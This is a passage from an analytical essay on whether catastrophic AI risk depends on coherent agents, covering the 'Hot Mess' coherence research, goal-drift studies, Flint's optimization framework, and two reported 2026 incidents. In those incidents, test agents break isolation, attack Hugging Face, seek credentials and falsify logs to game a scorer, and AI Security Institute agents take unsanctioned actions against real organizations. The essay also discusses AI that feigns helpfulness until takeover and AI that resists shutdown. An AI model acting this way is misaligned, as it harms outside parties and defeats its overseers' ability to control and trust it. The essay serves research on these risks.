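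### Does competition lead back to agents?

The objectors' most ambitious reply is that structural failure will produce the agents they worry about. The second half of *What failure looks like* supports them. Training tries out enormous numbers of policies and keeps those that perform well. Some of these policies may seek influence for its own sake. If they understand their situation, they will perform well too, because people give more power to systems that seem helpful, which makes seeming helpful the best way to gain influence.

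Influence-seeking systems behave well for as long as doing so helps them gain influence. Some may fail early, for example when an automated company takes its investors' money and disappears, and people will fix these failures. But if people fix small failures too well, they may never get a medium-sized warning. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster disrupts many automated systems at once, and the influence-seekers have more to gain by taking control than by cooperating. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang". It could also happen quietly, if generals gave an order and discovered that the automated army ignored it.

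Two commenters on the essay took this further. One complained that its wording misleads readers into imagining a future without robot armies, when the AI systems it describes would end up controlling or creating military power that humanity couldn't resist. The other suggested that AI-run companies might merge, because machines can avoid many of the difficulties people face when they coordinate. A country that allowed such mergers in order to gain an advantage could find its whole economy controlled by one AI, which might then turn against humanity. That structural failure would end in almost exactly the worst case the objectors describe.

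This is plausible, but competition favours whatever grows, and that isn't always an agent. An invasive weed can choke a lake without being coherent or wanting anything. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training will produce influence-seeking systems, though he finds it very plausible that they will appear by default. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require such systems, since ordinary companies outbidding people for land and energy would be enough.

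Even if the process did end with a dangerous agent, people might have to intervene much earlier. Methods for detecting influence-seeking would help a company choose which AI to put in charge of its factories, but they would do less to relieve the competition that made the company hand over control. But someone who worked only on competition might slow automation down without noticing that one of the systems was waiting for a crisis.

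The objectors could also claim that the production web is itself an agent. It keeps raising production when banks or regulators obstruct it, so it is goal-directed in the same sense as a robot vacuum that steers around a chair. Critch considers a definition that would allow this, under which an agent can be a process that runs across several other agents and continues when someone interferes with one of them. He decides against using it because he expects it to confuse people. If the objectors adopt it, they can still claim that agents are behind the worst outcomes, but they will have to study much more than individual AI systems. Nobody can retrain a market or switch it off, so aligning this agent would include work on competition law, taxation and treaties.

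## What trained AI systems show about coherence and goal pursuit

Most arguments about premise 1, that optimization pressure tends to produce coherent agents, rest on theorems, economics or comparisons with people and companies. Trained AI systems now provide some direct evidence, but it is hard to interpret because researchers have measured several different things and often call them all coherence.

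Suppose a user asks an AI system to buy the cheapest train ticket from Paris to Rome. If the user makes the same request a hundred times, how often the system buys the same ticket shows its consistency across repeated attempts. The user could measure the consistency of its stated preferences by asking which of two journeys it prefers, for many pairs, and checking whether the answers fit a single ranking. If the booking site crashes halfway through and the system still gets a ticket, it has shown persistence. If it saves the user's card details for purchases of its own, it is pursuing an aim that nobody assigned.

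A system can score high on one of these measures and low on another. For example, a system that always buys the same wrong ticket is consistent across attempts, but it may give up at the first error message. The objection depends most on persistence and unassigned aims, because the agent it describes keeps pursuing a goal its owners didn't choose.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

The best-known experiments, which concern repeated attempts, come from *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). In it, Hägele, Gema and colleagues tested co-author Sohl-Dickstein's hypothesis that greater intelligence goes with less coherence. They asked whether very capable AI will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by doing things that serve no goal. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

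To find out, they split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

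Error-incoherence is variance's share of the total error, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a bridge is 100 metres long, and an old model estimates its length at 104 metres half the time and 112 metres the other half. Its average estimate is 108, so its squared bias is 64. Each estimate is 4 metres from that average, so the variance is 16 and error-incoherence is 16/80, or 0.2. A new model estimates 98 metres half the time and 104 metres the other half. Its average is 101, so its squared bias is 1 and its variance is 9. The new model is more accurate, with a total error of 10 instead of 80, but its error-incoherence is 9/10, or 0.9.

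Hägele and colleagues needed other versions of the formula for tasks where the answers aren't numbers. For multiple-choice tests, where a model assigns a probability to each option, they replaced squared distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Two alternative formulas gave similar results.

For programming tasks they used unit tests, which are small automatic checks that code works. They scored each test 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and took all 1s as the target. With a single test this has an odd consequence. If the model's code passes with probability p, then

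bias² = (1 − p)²  and  variance = p(1 − p)

These add up to 1 − p, so error-incoherence is p(1 − p)/(1 − p), which equals p. A model that passes the test in one attempt out of ten has an error-incoherence of 0.1, and one that passes in nine out of ten has 0.9. The reason for a failure doesn't affect the result. If a model deliberately sabotaged one attempt in ten and wrote good code in the rest, 90% of its error would still count as variance.

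### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. They used multiple-choice questions on difficult science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), and programming problems from SWE-bench. They also asked about AI risk, including questions about being disconnected, in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. In most experiments they collected at least 30 answers to each question.

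They then grouped the questions by how long the models reasoned about them, or by how many actions an agent took. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher where the models reasoned or acted for longer. The open-ended questions have no correct answer from which to measure bias, so for those they measured only how much the answers differed. This variation also increased with the length of reasoning. Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently almost every time.

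Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues split attempts at the same question by median length. The longer attempts were much less consistent than the shorter ones, but about as accurate. This is a good check, but the question itself could still explain the result. Many questions may have a short, plausible argument for only one or two of the options, but a long one for any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more, whichever model was answering.

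The results for model size are mixed. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, variance also accounted for a smaller share of the larger models' remaining error. On the hardest questions, that share stayed about the same or grew with model size, though the trend is noisy. In a blog post about the work, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent and call the effect of long reasoning their most robust finding.

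Hägele and colleagues also built a small artificial task with an exactly known goal. They used an ordinary optimization program to generate many paths to the bottom of a mathematical function shaped like a narrow valley. They trained models of different sizes to predict the next step from the current position, then had each model produce its own path, starting each step where its last one ended. Variance accounted for a growing share of the error as the paths got longer. Larger models got closer to the bottom and reduced both bias and variance, but bias fell faster. The researchers conclude that the models learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

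Some of this inconsistency is easy to remove. Averaging o4-mini's answers to the science questions in groups reduced variance in proportion to group size and left bias unchanged. In the bridge example, averaging nine independent answers from the new model would cut its variance from 9 to 1 and its error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. This works for estimates, but an agent can't average several attempts at an action it can't undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget through their developers' settings also reduced the inconsistency slightly, except in Sonnet 4.

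These results give the doubters some support. If a system fails at long tasks in a different way each time, a single fixed, wrong goal is less likely to be the cause. But Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear targets and believe the models had been trained towards roughly the right ones. They point out that bias can also come from a training objective that differs from what the developers intended, and they worry that this kind of bias would account for most of the error as models become more capable. Their experiments therefore mostly leave out the case the objectors fear, in which training reliably produces a system that pursues the wrong thing.

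### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

The first version of the paper called the measure simply "incoherence". RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the name made it easy to confuse a share of statistical error with incoherence in the ordinary sense. Under this measure, a rock would be extremely coherent because it does the same thing every time. A model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as extremely incoherent, but he saw this as no reason to expect it to be bad at pursuing goals that conflict with ours.

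He also thought the paper emphasized the wrong results about size. He argued that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. In another model family, Gemma3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. He was willing to accept the finding about long tasks. He objected mainly to the conclusion that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues illustrate such an accident with an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

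One of the researchers replied to RobertM, agreeing with some of this and saying the word had caused a lot of confusion. The team had studied only whether a model makes the same errors in separate attempts, not how few errors it makes or whether its errors within a single attempt fit together. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence", although its abstract still predicts a future with accidents and less consistent pursuit of misaligned goals.

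The distinction between separate attempts and a single attempt matters a great deal for premise 1, because an agent could choose a different target each time it runs and pursue each one with great determination. Its behaviour would be highly inconsistent across runs, but any single run could be dangerous. Varying behaviour can also be good strategy. A commenter on RobertM's critique noted that ideal players of many games choose their moves at random, so an observer who treated variation as noise would wrongly conclude that an excellent player was confused.

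RobertM had a similar objection to the valley experiment. He argued that a small model that wanders off the path has a large bias because it lacks ability, so its failure isn't evidence that it prefers the wrong destination. David Johnston, who defended part of the paper, thought the experiment was at least some evidence that models learn the right target before they learn to optimize well. He also found inconsistent failures a little reassuring. If a system's abilities carry over to new situations better than its intended goals do, its failures should usually consist of competently pursuing the same wrong goal, so random failures are evidence against that kind of system. RobertM replied that a deceptive system would look friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it, whether bias or variance made up more of its error.

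Johnston's inference seems sound, but he calls a well-calibrated version of the paper's claim "extremely weak evidence". The inference applies best to systems that don't know they are being tested or don't care.

A more theoretical argument in the paper is weaker still. Hägele and colleagues observe that systems that optimize one fixed objective make up a zero share of all the ways a system could change over time. In the post, RobertM responds with a passage by the model Claude Opus 4.5, which points out that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English. Developers train their systems rather than choosing them at random, and they are working hard to make them finish long and difficult tasks.

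Hägele and colleagues also included Sohl-Dickstein's earlier survey, in which one group of people ranked animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. In the discussion under RobertM's critique, one commenter agreed that Google was probably more coherent when it had fewer than ten employees, but noted that it is much more capable now. The commenter suggested separating relative coherence, or how well a system uses the parts it has, from absolute coherence, or how much it can organize toward a task. For example, a small firm that wastes 5% of its 10 hours of work gets 9.5 useful hours, while a large firm that wastes 40% of its 1,000 hours gets 600. The large firm is less coherent in the relative sense but still gets far more done. A powerful system with low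 relative coherence could therefore still be very dangerous.

The models in the paper were the frontier models of summer 2025. Neither the paper nor the blog post extends the results to 2026 models, so the finding about long tasks may or may not hold for the systems that now do the longest tasks.

### Stated preferences

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' stated preferences are coherent by asking the models to choose between pairs of outcomes and checking how well a single utility function could account for the answers. The fit was better for larger models, which is the most direct support for premise 1 from a measurement of preferences. Cyclic preferences, which a money pump exploits, also become rarer as models grow.

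Other researchers have disputed how stable these preferences are. If a model prefers whichever of Rome and Paris the question lists first, a utility function that averages over both orders may describe a preference that the model doesn't have. The method also makes the model name one option in each pair, even if it has the preferential gaps that Thornley described, so researchers could easily mistake a gap for indifference.

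Even perfectly consistent answers would not show whether the preferences guide what the model does. A system might rank a hundred outcomes without contradiction when asked, but the ranking might have no effect on how it fixes software. So the finding supports the objectors on coherence, but much less on goal-directedness.

### Persistence on long tasks

One commenter on RobertM's critique found it absurd that agents could become less coherent as they became more capable, when the whole industry was trying to make them work for longer. The usual measure of progress on this is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August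 2025. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons beyond that.

This is compatible with what Hägele and colleagues found. A given model may fail more erratically on longer tasks, even though each new model gets further before it fails. Suppose a model has a constant chance of going wrong in each hour and completes 16-hour tasks half the time. It would complete 32-hour tasks a quarter of the time, and its failures could be random. A successor with half the hourly chance of going wrong would complete 32-hour tasks half the time.

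The trend fits Soares's prediction that systems able to finish long tasks will behave as though they want things. But METR assigns the tasks, so a longer horizon is evidence that a system keeps pursuing a goal someone else chose.

A model can also fail a task because it doesn't fully use its abilities. For example, it might be able to look up prices and compare them accurately but stop after three shops when it could have checked twenty. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) tried to separate this kind of failure from a lack of ability. They measured how well a model could do each part of a task, estimated how well it would do on the whole task if it fully used those abilities, and compared this with its actual performance. Most of the models they tested were not fully goal-directed by this measure.

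Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones over a long period. Every model drifted to some extent, but the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The doubters can fairly say that goal pursuit in these systems was incomplete and could erode, though the objectors can reply that the best agent was already quite hard to distract and that developers have good reason to remove the remaining drift.

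### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did and how they reasoned. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both of which study AI risk.

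OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a computer-security test in which each agent had to break into a target program through a specific weakness. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken in the intended way, though nobody meant to set impossible tasks. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack.

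Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the answers without completing the tasks. They could have submitted those answers and passed, but they had read a paper about the test and wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they got the answers. They spent the next few days trying to defeat this imaginary check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

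Wijk and colleagues looked more closely at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI system labeled each agent's reasoning, and an agent could receive several labels. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents, an interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89, and helping peers as a reason in 21. When it picked a main motive for each agent, about 60% were classified as wanting to understand or reach the scorer.

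The agents persisted on a large scale. When one approach failed, they tried others, and the work continued as individual agents came and went. The agent that had started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer organized several lines of research and, while it was active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. This persistence resembles one of Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes, whether or not the group was an agent. But it wasn't completely robust, because activity fell sharply after many agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators.

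Some of the agents also weighed risks and benefits much as a maximizer would. One was about to end its run with an experiment that might have revealed something about the scorer. It called the experiment off after estimating that it would help in less than 5% of cases and that the risk of spoiling its own task might be above 20%. Other agents accepted such risks to help the group, often because they thought they had already failed. One with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then concluded "Sacrifice rational" after its peers urged it on.

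The agents also overwrote one another's work, set off false alarms, and confidently predicted events that didn't happen. One announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. Yet they got into Hugging Face, which is what one would expect if capability can outpace coherence in the relative sense.

Much of this supports the objection. No one had asked the agents to attack another company, and many wrote that doing so was outside their task. A few expressed ethical doubts. One refused to take part, and another avoided its most destructive options but continued with the rest. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. They sought access and credentials because these might be useful later, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. They also tried to falsify the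 records of their own actions.

But the agents did most of this to get a passing score on a test that OpenAI had set. They pursued the score instead of the skill it was supposed to measure. This fits Christiano's expectation that systems trained for high reward will come to want reward, or something that goes with it, much better than it fits an agent with a long-term plan for the world. It also fits the advice of Hägele and colleagues to worry relatively more about reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Greenblatt (2026) writes in his summary of the investigation that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. When they tampered with records, their target was nearly always the automated scorer.

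Helping peers is the best candidate for an aim that nobody assigned. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to do it, which a system pursuing only its own score would not do. But one researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so they may just have carried a useful habit into a situation where it did harm. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

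The high rate of agreement among the agents isn't evidence of consistency across repeated attempts, because they were reading each other's messages, and news of a breakthrough drew hundreds of them to the same project within hours. The sample was also far from random. The records covered only agents that had found the board, so they don't show how many of the tens of thousands of others would have joined.

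Caution is also needed because about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent and didn't intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, accounted for about 5%. The figures for motives are also less certain than the fact that the attack took place, because the records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They found that these agents often made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about.

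### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

A second incident that month better indicates how often such behaviour occurs, because the testers also counted the runs without it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July while testing agents on two computer-security challenges. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, the attempts were unsuccessful and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

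The agents misbehaved in about 8% of runs. If all 122 runs had been repeats of one task by one model, and staying within bounds had been the target, the formula for a single unit test would give an error-incoherence of 0.92, which is close to a perfect hot mess. But AISI's *Incident Report* describes the activity as sustained and directed at real people and organizations, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute also saw "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours". A system can behave well in most runs and methodically pursue a harmful plan in the rest. Someone who runs such a system thousands of times a day will care less about its average behaviour than about what it does in the 8% of runs where it misbehaves.

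Doubters can point out that AISI disabled some of the models' safeguards and deliberately gave them internet access, because it wanted to know the most they could do. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm that summarized the report, AISI also hadn't told the models explicitly what they weren't allowed to do there. An agent that goes too far in solving a challenge when nobody has set limits may be following its instructions too eagerly. That would be another case of persistence toward an assigned goal, and clearer instructions might prevent a lot of it. But they wouldn't necessarily have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, where many agents recognized that what they were doing was out of bounds and did it anyway.

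## Whether the worst case can be analysed without the agent model

Premise 3, that researchers cannot analyse the most catastrophic outcomes without agent models, is hard to assess because the two sides mean different things by "agent". Flint means anything that turns observations into actions by a fixed policy, while the objectors mean something that pursues goals more or less coherently.

A system can be an agent in one of these senses and not in the other. The robot that stops at a wall has a fixed policy and no goal. A car company may keep trying to sell more cars for fifty years while it replaces all its managers, rewrites its rules and moves its factories. It is goal-directed, but it would be hard to find a fixed policy in it or to say exactly where its inputs arrive. So a researcher could drop the assumption of a fixed policy and still study goal-directed systems, but would give something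 up, because the best-known power-seeking theorems concern agents whose reward function never changes.

### Optimization without an agent

Flint had already tried to describe such systems in another way in his 2020 essay "The ground of optimization". He defined an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to evolve toward a small set of configurations (the target set) from anywhere in a larger set (the basin of attraction), despite disturbances along the way. The definition covers the whole system, so it doesn't require separating the agent from the environment.

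One of his examples is a computer running a program that finds the square root of 2. The program tries to make (x² − 2)² as small as possible. It starts with a guess, such as x = 1, and keeps moving the guess downhill:

new x = x − 0.05 · 4x(x² − 2)

The first few guesses are 1, 1.2, 1.33 and 1.39. If an intruder then changes the guess to 1.9, the next guesses are 1.29, 1.38 and 1.41, and the program soon reaches the same answer as before. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed an important variable while they were running. This one recovers, but only within limits. If the intruder changes the guess to −1 instead, the program settles on −1.41, and if the intruder scrambles the code, it may not settle on anything.

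Flint describes builders in the same way. A sealed chamber that holds a building crew, their food, their materials and a blueprint tends to evolve toward a configuration with a house in it. If someone removes a wall at night, the crew puts it back the next day. A tree also grows toward its full size after losing a branch, but it can't be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. Even its DNA does nothing without the cells around it, so the DNA isn't a separate optimizer.

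This definition includes a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley, and Flint accepted that it also includes a galaxy with a large black hole. He conceded that he did not yet have a good definition of agency or of whatever should replace it. *Defining optimization* lists simple systems of this kind as a difficult case, because people usually care about optimization when it is surprising or impressive.

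One reviewer of Flint's essay thought it left out learning, which lets an agent steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. If we ignore this, the reviewer argued, "optimization risks" will include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need quite different remedies from those for AI. The reviewer also noted that Flint gave a tree as his example of a system that optimizes without being an agent, but gave no example of such an AI.

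This criticism is largely right. Under Flint's definition, a ball with a robot to help it is a stronger optimizing system than a ball on its own, because it gets past more obstacles. But the definition doesn't explain how the robot gets past an obstacle that nobody anticipated. Dovetail answers that the robot must hold some model of its surroundings, which reintroduces much of what the objectors mean by an agent.

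### A dangerous plan from a harmless predictor

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, tells the story of a researcher who has built a language model that predicts text very well. The model has no memory between answers and no wishes about the future, and it can think coherently for only about ten seconds at a time. The researcher asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the researcher asks for a better way, the model writes a short program. The program would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and run the code.

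To write this program, the model only needs to have learned that software can turn ideas into working programs. It doesn't need a hidden goal. In the story, the researcher reads the program and doesn't run it. Veedrac then imagines what could have happened if the researcher had run it. The program might have crashed or ordered too many paperclips. But one of the many copies of the model might have written code to coordinate the others. Later copies could have improved that code, until one well-organized branch shut down its rivals and took over every computer it could reach. This could have happened even though the original model had no bad motives for an engineer to find.

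Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from very good answers, because some of the most effective ways to do almost anything are disastrous. Banning one disastrous method may only lead to another. For example, if the researcher forbids the model to call itself, it can output code that calls another model. This supports Flint's advice to study whole systems, since the predictor became dangerous only in combination with a computer network and a person willing to run its code.

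But Veedrac also grants that the structure built around the model could be considered an agent, and expects any AI catastrophe to involve agents eventually, because very little else could destroy humanity so reliably. On this view, agents are still the worst case, as the objectors claim, but the analysis has to start earlier, with a system that has no goals of its own.

SJ Beard (2026), in *Agency is not a natural kind*, is less persuaded by the story. Beard thinks that pure optimization is rare in anything larger than the basic processes of physics, because larger systems that attempt it tend to collapse, and that people don't have to build strong optimizers. Many things certainly have to go right in the story for the paperclips to be made. However, the refusal of Veedrac's researcher to run the program is less comforting now than it was in 2022, because many people already let coding agents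 run what a model writes and give it the results.

### Three results restated

The objectors usually explain resistance to shutdown, power-seeking and the learning of wrong goals in terms of what an agent wants, but all three can be at least partly restated in Flint's terms.

An agent resists shutdown because it would achieve less of its goal if it were off. Rohin Shah restated this in a comment on Flint's essay. He wrote that as AI systems become more general, they reach their targets despite more kinds of disturbance, and one of these may be a person trying to turn them off. This version still describes the danger, and it suggests testing a system by interrupting it and seeing whether it gets back on course.

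However, the restatement doesn't tell us which disturbances the system will resist. Flicking an off switch is a tiny physical change, yet it can stop a very powerful optimizing system. Another commenter argued that we can't usefully measure the size of a disturbance unless we already know which part of the system is doing the optimizing. An explanation in terms of beliefs is better at predicting resistance. A robot that believes its off switch is disconnected has no reason to guard it, but gains one if it learns that the switch works. Someone who knows only that the robot has always reached its target so far can't predict this change. The belief is a physical state, so a complete physical description would include it, but only as an unlabelled pattern among billions of numbers.

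The count behind the power-seeking theorems holds up better without the agent model. In the toy case, we get the same count if we pick one of the four final states at random as the machine's target, so the count requires no rewards or beliefs. Turner and Tadepalli's later theorem is also close to Flint's way of thinking, because it depends on how easily a decision-maker can be redirected. Flint calls a system retargetable if a very small change would give it a different target. A robot that carries a vase to one spot will carry it to another after a change to a few memory cells, but no such change will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley.

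Trade-offs are harder to restate. The machine in the toy case would risk destruction to stay on, but how much risk it would accept depended on how much it valued each outcome. A target set can't express this, because a state is either in it or not. The machine will accept any risk short of certain destruction if only the best state is a target, and no risk if shutdown is a target too. Some readers suggested replacing the target set with a utility function. Flint worried that every system would then count as optimizing something, the problem Shah had raised about coherence arguments. Flint came to think this could be avoided with a measure of how tightly a system's preferences constrain where it ends up, but he didn't have one.

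As an example of learning the wrong goal, suppose engineers train a delivery robot on streets where every customer has a red door. It may learn to go to red doors instead of customers. In Flint's terms, the two targets coincide on the training streets and separate on a street where the customer's door is blue. Engineers can find the fault by changing the colours and watching where the robot goes, without settling what its goal really is. Flint suggested a similar test for alignment, in which an AI is added to a person who is trying to get something done. If the AI is aligned, the two together should still head for the same result, only faster or more reliably.

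Intent alignment asks whether an AI is trying to do what its operators want. Shah could not find a way to restate it in terms of Flint's account, which deliberately leaves out trying. This omission matters most for deception. Suppose one AI helps people because it wants to, and another helps them only until it can take over. Both behave the same way in every test that people can safely run. They would behave differently if people could no longer stop them, but nobody can set up that situation as an experiment. To tell the two apart in time, researchers would have to look inside them for something like a plan, or a belief about being tested.

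Researchers can state the worst case without agents, but they then lose much of their ability to predict what a system will do in a new situation from its beliefs and preferences. People predict one another from beliefs and desires while knowing that both can change, so this kind of prediction doesn't require a fixed policy. This part of premise 3 therefore supports describing systems as goal-directed much more than it supports the agent model that Flint criticizes.

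### How the agent model can distort design

Flint also worries about how the agent model affects the people and machines that use it. Three of his twelve pitfalls apply directly to the worst case.

Flint describes what he calls the agency hand-off fallacy. If engineers assume that a powerful AI must have an unchanging decision procedure, they will expect a single moment at which they hand over influence to it. They then seem to have to either solve a long list of philosophical and technical problems before that moment or release a system they don't fully trust. He thinks they overlook designs that people could keep changing afterwards.

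The objectors can reply that a point of no return doesn't depend on how anyone describes the system. If an AI could eventually prevent people from changing it, they have to get it right before then, even if it rewrites its own code every day, as Dovetail's self-improving agent might. But Flint is right that engineers shouldn't assume such a point is unavoidable. Many objectors would agree, since they want to build systems that accept correction.

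He is also concerned that an AI programmed to see itself as a fixed policy might not understand people who try to modify it, because its model of itself doesn't include the possibility of being changed. The objectors usually fear an AI that understands what the engineers want to do and stops them to protect its present goal. Giving the AI a better model of itself would remove the confusion, but it could also make the AI better at resisting modification.

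Flint also expects the agent model to create a bias toward conflict. If one AI sees another's behaviour as the product of an unchangeable algorithm, it may decide that negotiation is pointless and fight. But agents with fixed preferences can have good reasons to negotiate. Suppose two AIs both want the same 10 hours of computing time. If they fight, each has an even chance of getting all of it and loses the equivalent of 3 hours, so each gets 5 − 3 = 2 hours on average. If they split the time, each gets 5 hours. Neither has to change its preferences to prefer the split. Flint's point still holds for an AI that misjudges what its opponent would accept, but a better model of the opponent would solve that problem without abandoning the agent model.

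The pitfalls about correction and conflict concern machines that use the agent model themselves. Researchers can analyse an AI as an agent without building that model into it. Flint makes a similar distinction when he says that engineers may use thermodynamics to insulate a house, but the house doesn't use thermodynamics to think about itself. So the warnings about these two pitfalls are good advice about what to program into an AI, but they have little bearing on premise 3.

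Beard suggests that calling AI systems goal-directed might help to make them so, because descriptions of AI can end up in its training data or influence how people train it. Uranium can't be affected this way. According to Beard, the physicist Leo Szilard told workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them, which made people more careful without changing the uranium. A commenter answered that economic pressure will lead somebody to build an AI that runs companies, whatever safety researchers call it. Beard accepted that the pressure exists but thought that markets and companies are less single-minded than the commenter assumed. The commenter's reply shows that a change of vocabulary won't remove the danger, but it doesn't show that vocabulary has no effect. Researchers could test that by training models on different descriptions.

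### Where the agent is when many copies act together

*A phylogeny of agents* describes an ant colony in which each ant follows a few simple rules. If someone moves the food, the colony adapts, and if someone blocks a path, it finds another. The colony pursues food in a way that no single ant does.

Groups of AI systems raise the same question with more capable members. When hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an observer could have treated each running copy, the model that most of them shared, or the whole group with its message board as an agent. Under Flint's definition, the observer wouldn't have to choose, because it would be enough that the group kept heading for the same target as members came and went. But anyone trying to stop the attack would need to know whether to shut down one copy, a few coordinators or every copy.

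Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, wants a theory of what he calls hierarchical agency, in which agents can consist of other agents. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview by Daniel Filan, he borrows a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which something is an agent if it can be described briefly and efficiently in terms of beliefs and goals. For example, "The cat is chasing the mouse" is far shorter than a physical description of the cat. By this test, a company, its departments and its employees can all be agents at the same time.

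Game theory works well for relations between agents on the same level, such as two companies, but Kulveit thinks no theory works as well for the relation between a company and its own employees. Theories of voting derive a collective result from individual preferences, but that result is a decision or a contract, not another agent with beliefs and goals. His example of what these theories leave out is a cult. Its members approve of what they are doing, so their preferences match the cult's almost perfectly, yet they seem to have lost some of their agency to it. Comparing preferences alone would not reveal that loss.

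He also admits, in *Hierarchical agency*, that he has no satisfactory account of what makes a group of agents a single agent. A commenter on that post proposed a simple model in which a choice counts as intentional if it would be the single best option for some set of beliefs and preferences. Suppose two players can each pick heads, pick tails or flip a coin. If a player thinks the other can anticipate any definite choice, flipping may be the single best option, so both players may flip intentionally. But for the pair, flipping both coins gives an average of the four definite combinations, which can never be better than the best of them. So the pair's choice is not intentional, even though each player's may be.

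This suggests how a group of copies could fail to be an agent even if every copy is one, but it is far from a method for examining hundreds of real systems. More developed mathematics is starting to appear for what happens inside a single model. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) represents a model's hidden tendencies as subagents and studies how they combine into a coherent whole. In this theory, bringing out a benevolent persona also creates a hostile counterpart, and bringing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than reinforcing the benevolent one alone.

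Agency can also be divided among parts that aren't agents. *Decomposing agency* separates it into goals, knowledge of the situation, and the abilities to plan and to act. People already divide these among themselves. Someone who knows what they want may ask a coach for a plan, and a doctor may act on the wishes of a patient in a coma. AI could take this further. A company might keep its goal in a text file, use one model to gather facts and another to make plans, and have hundreds of model copies carry out the plans.

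Such a system could be easier to correct, because people could change the goal by editing the file. The planner might have no ulterior motives, just as someone can work out how a burglar would enter their house without wanting to burgle it. But *Decomposing agency* also acknowledges that it may be hard to build a very good planner without accidentally giving it goals. Even a planner with no goals of its own might recommend protecting the file, if the company asked for the plan most likely to achieve what the file says. Researchers could miss this if they inspected each part separately, so they would still have to analyse the goal-directed behaviour of the whole system.

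### Adding a frame or replacing one

Hierarchical and decomposed agency make the idea of an agent more flexible, because they let an agent's boundary move, let an agent contain other agents, and let an agent's parts be far apart. This weakens the case for giving up the idea. *We are confused about agency* argues that the concept is complicated and many-sided, like the concept of life, and that existing ideas are probably enough to explain most of it. Biologists have learned a great deal about living things without agreeing on whether viruses are alive.

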